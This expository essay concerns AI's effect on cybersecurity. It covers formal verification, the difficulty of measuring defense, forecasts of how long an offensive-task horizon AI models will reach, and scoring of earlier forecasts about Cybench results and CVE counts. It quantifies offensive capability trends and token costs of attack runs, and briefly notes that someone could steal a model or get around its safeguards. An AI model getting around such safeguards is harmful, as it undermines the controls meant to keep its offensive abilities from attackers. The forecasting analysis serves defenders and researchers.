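A formal proof can show that a program is safe with respect to a precisely stated property, which a search that finds no vulnerabilities cannot do. The proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that the program behaves as specified on every input the proof covers. Such proofs once required too much work for most software. Verifying the small operating system kernel seL4, for example, took about 20 person-years.

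In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, in some cases after repairing bugs. If a proof rules out memory errors, attackers can't find any within the proof's scope, however good their models are. Defenders therefore don't have to keep finding those errors before attackers do, as they would in the race that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

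These proofs are narrow in scope, however. The proof for one RISC-V library covers only memory errors, in single-threaded test programs with inputs up to a set size. Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code. Another way to remove whole groups of flaws, which Xiao and colleagues recommend, is to rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. Mozilla has done this for parts of Firefox but can't stop other work to rewrite decades of older code.

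Detection gives defenders another chance after an exploit works, because the attacker usually still has to move through the network and take something. Microsoft's benchmark CTI-REALM tests whether AI agents can read reports about attacks and write rules that detect similar activity in system records. This is useful defensive work, but a good score does not show whether a model would notice an attack that no report has described, or how many false alarms its rules would cause in a real organization.

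### Why defense is harder to measure

Offensive tests are easier to score than repairs because a machine can check the result, such as whether a model read a secret file. A repair must fix the flaw without breaking anything else, and the usual tests cover only part of what a program does. The success of a defense as a whole is even harder to observe because it consists largely of attacks that did not happen.

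Developers also have a stronger reason to measure offense than defense, because they need to know whether a new model is dangerous before they release it. Governments test models for the same purpose. As a result, researchers have published several doubling times for offensive tasks, but seemingly none for repairing flaws, installing patches or detecting intruders. The slowest steps in defense also depend least on AI models, so a benchmark of models would not capture them. To follow progress in defense, researchers would need to record how long it takes to patch machines after a real flaw is discovered, and what share of machines remains exposed each week.

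Without such figures, nobody can calculate an overall balance, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. The differences between systems are clearer. A browser that updates itself every week can benefit from a large search for flaws, because most users get the fixes soon afterwards. Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices often can't, because their owners may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown or for the manufacturer to supply new software, and some devices never get a fix. If nobody will patch a device, publishing the fix brings only the harm in Rescorla's comparison. The device's owner is worse off unless attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and has to keep the device off the internet, detect intruders or replace it.

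## Making a forecast, and how past forecasts have done

A maintainer deciding how many people will handle next year's bug reports needs to estimate how many reports to expect. A forecaster starts by choosing an outcome that someone else could check afterwards. For example, the forecaster could predict that by April 2027 some publicly available model will find half the flaws in a named test set, with one attempt of 50 million tokens at each. A prediction that models will become dangerous hackers is too vague to score. The forecaster also has to specify the stage, such as discovery or exploitation, and who has the model.

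The forecaster then fixes the scaffold and the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. The results indicate what almost anyone could achieve on a low budget, as well as what a well-funded group could achieve on a high one.

### A worked example

AISI's July 2026 analysis provides a starting point. The best models of April 2026 had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

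h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

The table projects both horizons 12 months ahead using AISI's two estimates of the doubling time. Each percentage is the chance of solving a task that takes an expert 40 hours, assuming a logistic curve with slope b = 0.7.

| Date and doubling time | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 2 hours (16%) | 14 hours (58%) |
| April 2027, doubling every 8 months | 6 hours (36%) | 40 hours (80%) |
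| April 2027, doubling every 4.7 months | 12 hours (54%) | 82 hours (89%) |

The larger budget multiplies the horizon by seven, which is 2.8 doublings. That equals about 13 months of progress at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. Someone who pays for 20 times as many tokens today can therefore do roughly what the smaller budget will allow in May 2027 or later.

These figures are scenarios, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Nobody has tested whether a model with an estimated 14-hour horizon succeeds at 14-hour tasks, let alone 82-hour ones. AISI also says its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls as tasks get longer, so the percentages are even less certain than the horizons. For example, if b were 0.35, the 16% in the table would be 47%.

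The table also assumes that the jump in April 2026 was permanent. If the new models only brought forward gains that would have come anyway, the horizon with 2.5 million tokens would return to the old trend and reach about 4 hours in April 2027, even at the faster rate. With 50 million tokens, the table's forecast could instead be too low, because AISI found a steeper trend at that budget. If that trend stayed 60% steeper than the 4.7-month trend, the horizon would reach about 240 hours.

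A forecaster can check such long horizons by estimating how many tokens they would require. No model completed AISI's 20-hour corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If token use grows in proportion to task length, an 82-hour task would need about 120 million, more than twice the budget, so the 82-hour scenario is possible only if models become more efficient. Output tokens per solved puzzle fell about fourfold in the year to April 2026, but a 240-hour task would require a sevenfold reduction.

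### Allowing for error

Both the starting horizon and the growth rate are uncertain. Suppose the true horizon with 2.5 million tokens is between half and double AISI's estimate of 2 hours, an error of one doubling either way. Suppose also that the doubling time is between 4 and 8 months, so a year brings 2.25 doublings, give or take 0.75. If the two errors are independent and both ranges have the same confidence level, the combined error is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 doublings either way.

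The central forecast for April 2027 is 9.5 hours, with a range of 4 to 23 hours. For April 2028 it is 45 hours, with a range of 13 to 158 hours. The second range is wider because the error in the growth rate has twice as long to accumulate. More precise tests of current models would do the most to improve the one-year forecast, while the two-year forecast depends more on the growth rate. Neither range allows for a change in the trend.

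### From test tasks to real software

Unlike AISI's puzzles, real code may contain no flaw at all. A forecaster can estimate how much this matters by running a current model on both the puzzles and a real program whose flaws they already know. Suppose the model solves 80% of the two-hour puzzles but finds only 20% of the flaws that would take an expert two hours. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1 on the puzzles and 1 to 4 on the real program, which is 16 times lower. If that factor stayed the same, a later model that solved 94% of the puzzles, with odds of about 16 to 1, would find about half of the flaws.

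That calculation assumes the factor stays at 16, but it may not, because models can improve at different rates on different security tasks. For example, GLM-5.3's exploitation scores rose much faster than its CyberGym score.

Forecasting the number of published vulnerabilities also requires estimating how many findings people can check. Fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer after five months, so a correct forecast of discoveries could still overstate the number published by a factor of more than ten.

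### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Testing every new model with 50 or 100 million tokens per attempt is expensive. AISI says it is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs but has not yet published one. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered. They look at how quickly patients who were still ill had been recovering, rather than assume the remaining patients will never recover.

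The same approach works for token budgets. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, each limited to 10 million tokens, ten succeed within 2.5 million tokens, nine more by 5 million and eight more by 10 million, which leaves 73 unfinished. In each of the last two doublings, about 10% of the runs still going succeeded. If that rate continued for three more doublings, to 80 million tokens, about 47 runs would have succeeded. Adding eight or nine successes per doubling, as a straight line would, gives about 52.

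Both predictions fail if the unfinished runs are stuck on something that more tokens can't fix. The forecaster can test the method on an older model whose runs already extend to 50 million tokens, by predicting the result at 50 million from only the first 10 million. But newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a method that works on last year's models may underestimate how well this year's will do.

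Runs with small token budgets also tell us little about the hardest tasks, such as the AISI puzzles that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens. The time a human expert needs for these tasks gives at least a rough estimate of the tokens required. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

### How earlier forecasts did

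Several forecasts made since late 2024 can now be checked against what happened. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated scores on the Cybench security puzzles. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast the number of CVEs in 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*). Anthropic estimated how soon a competitor would match Claude Mythos Preview.

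| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 66% on Cybench in January 2026 | 82% by the end of 2025 | 16 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 90% on Cybench in December 2026 | 100% by April 2026 | At least 8 months too late |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
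| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 60% chance that OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium | OpenAI raised it | Right, with little confidence |
| FIRST, February 2026 | 59,427 CVEs in 2026 | 100,222 by November 13 | Outcome at least 69% higher |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 6 to 18 months until a competitor matches Mythos Preview | Under a month on AISI's first tests | At least 5 months too long |

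Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in two steps. They fitted a straight line to the general ability of the best models over time, measured by Elo, a rating based on people's choices between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts Elo into a benchmark score:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

The second step used results from 17 models run on Cybench with a simple scaffold and up to 2 million tokens per attempt. Those results alone gave a forecast of 55% for January 2026. Adding the best published scores raised the forecast to 66%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 82%, because developers choose their own scaffolds and budgets.

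The forecast curve rises from 66% in January to 90% in December and reaches 82% around July 2026, so the actual score of 82% came about six months early. The 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. By April 7, 2026, at the start of that interval, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic used. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from models older than OpenAI's o1, which introduced long reasoning, and that progress might therefore be faster than they predicted.

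The AI Digest respondents also underestimated scores on Cybench. From the few dozen explanations they gave, Epoch AI infers that many expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The respondents' 60% forecast about OpenAI's risk rating was right but deserves little credit, because its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0 for a 100% forecast.

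A smaller group of nine forecasters appeared to do much better. Their latest estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* was 82.6%, almost exactly the result. But people can update a Metaculus forecast until the question closes, so the group may have settled on this number after companies had published the scores.

### FIRST's forecast of CVEs

FIRST's forecast for 2025 was off by 7.48%. For 2026, it gave a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST made the interval lopsided to leave more room for high totals.

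That caution may not have been enough. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by November 13, and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, about twice that tracker's total for all of 2025. VulnCheck's total will stay inside the interval only if it grows by an average of no more than 364 CVEs a day over the last 48 days of the year. Google counted about 346 a day in August, and the pace seems to have risen since. The experts Greig cited in late September expected 96,000 by the end of December, but both trackers had passed that number by mid-November.

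In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reported that CVEs were running 46% above FIRST's forecast, but this was misleading because it used a baseline of 43,757 for the year instead of FIRST's published median. The 20,293 CVEs from January to April put the year on course for about 62,000, only 4% above that median, so almost all of the forecast's error came after April.

Gamblin then fitted a new trend to data through April and predicted 65,632 for the year. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that FIRST revised its forecast to about 66,000 in June. Gamblin's monthly figures imply about 56,000 CVEs by November 13, and VulnCheck counted 78% more. Fitting the newest data did not help much because the pace changed again almost immediately.

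Gamblin thought that most of the early growth came from cataloguing. GitHub's advisory team published 4,313 CVEs in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, although VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the total. Gamblin could be right about the early months and Bressers about the later ones. Forecasts of discovery should therefore model changes in cataloguing separately.

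### Anthropic's estimate of its lead

Anthropic's forecast is difficult to score because it did not specify a test for similar ability. The quick match Axios reported was with the early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one Anthropic had given its partners. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench two months before the low end of Anthropic's range, but was still clearly behind on ExploitGym. The estimate was therefore too long on some tests and possibly right on others. Naming one test and one version of the model in the forecast would have avoided the dispute.

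### Extrapolation, panels and compute

The extrapolation by Pimpale and colleagues missed the 2025 Cybench result by 16 percentage points, and the survey missed it by 20. This doesn't show that extrapolation is generally better, because it is only one benchmark and Pimpale and colleagues published a few weeks after the survey closed. The survey's error was larger on Cybench than on the other three benchmarks scored in percentages. Its median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and it overestimated SWE-bench Verified by 7 points.

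AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's staff beat most other respondents at forecasting results on Cybench, a security benchmark. However, two of the three staff members it names overestimated progress on a test of AI research, and the third overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. They may have done well on Cybench because they expected fast progress in general, rather than because they understood security better. The comparison also includes only staff who agreed to publish their names.

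Pimpale and colleagues provide the best comparison between forecasts based on calendar time and those based on training compute. They used 38 models and six general benchmarks, none of them in security. They fitted each method to older models and measured how well it predicted the scores of the best newer ones. Besides Elo, they tried PC-1, a single number that summarizes what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

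| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute in both two-step methods, and slightly worse when used alone. Release date is also easier to use, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. Compute works better when the forecast covers ordinary models as well as the best ones, since a small model and a large one can come out on the same day. Across all 38 models, predicting the score directly from compute gave a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date.

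Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores through Elo, a method with a typical error of 9.5 points in these tests, but their forecast missed by 16 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, while the Cybench forecast was made 11 months ahead. A forecaster should therefore test a method over the same length of time as the real forecast, and widen the range if that is impossible.

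There are few current forecasts of vulnerability discovery. AISI publishes a trend but says it is not a prediction, and no government seems to have published a numerical forecast. FIRST's median forecasts are 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, which would require the count to fall by about half. AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, but the survey closed on January 25, before the April jump.

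The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP, which covers AI more broadly. One objection in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* is that the answers to a central question can't be read as probabilities. The question asks what share of the panel will choose each scenario for AI progress, so someone who is 99% sure that the share will be 30% gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure.

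### What could bend the trend

Money limits large searches sooner than single attempts. If a task ten times as long as AISI's corporate attack needs 5 to 27 times as many tokens, a run with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $425 to $2,300 instead of $85. Many attackers could afford one such run, but a thousand would cost at least $425,000. A slowdown in training would affect the trend more directly. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date predicts ability because it reflects better methods and more training compute, so the trend would flatten if methods stopped improving or compute stopped growing.

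If token prices fell tenfold, a fixed dollar budget would buy ten times as many tokens. AISI's results imply that the extra tokens would lengthen the horizon about 4.5 times, as much as ten months of progress at the faster doubling time. A forecast for a fixed dollar budget should therefore rise faster than one for a fixed token budget whenever prices are falling.

The number of discoveries depends on the supply of easy flaws as well as the models' ability. In the invented program with 40 flaws, a model ten times as likely to find each flaw would make only nine or ten more discoveries in the same number of runs, until few flaws remain. If that chance doubled every 4.7 months, the tenfold improvement would take about 16 months. Exponential progress in models would then produce discoveries in one program at a steady rate that eventually falls. The industry's total could still rise quickly for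 a while as people search programs that AI has not yet examined.

Restricting access to a model delays outsiders' use of its abilities. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, and OpenAI reserved versions of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards for approved defenders. A forecast of what attackers can do should therefore start from the models they can get. If those models are six months behind the best ones and horizons double every 4.7 months, their horizons are about 40% as long. The restrictions matter less if someone steals a model or gets around its safeguards.

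AI systems that do AI research could shorten the doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After two years, a 2-hour horizon would grow to about 220 hours, compared with 69 hours if the doubling time stayed constant. After one year, the horizons would be 14 and 12 hours, a difference far too small for current tests to detect.
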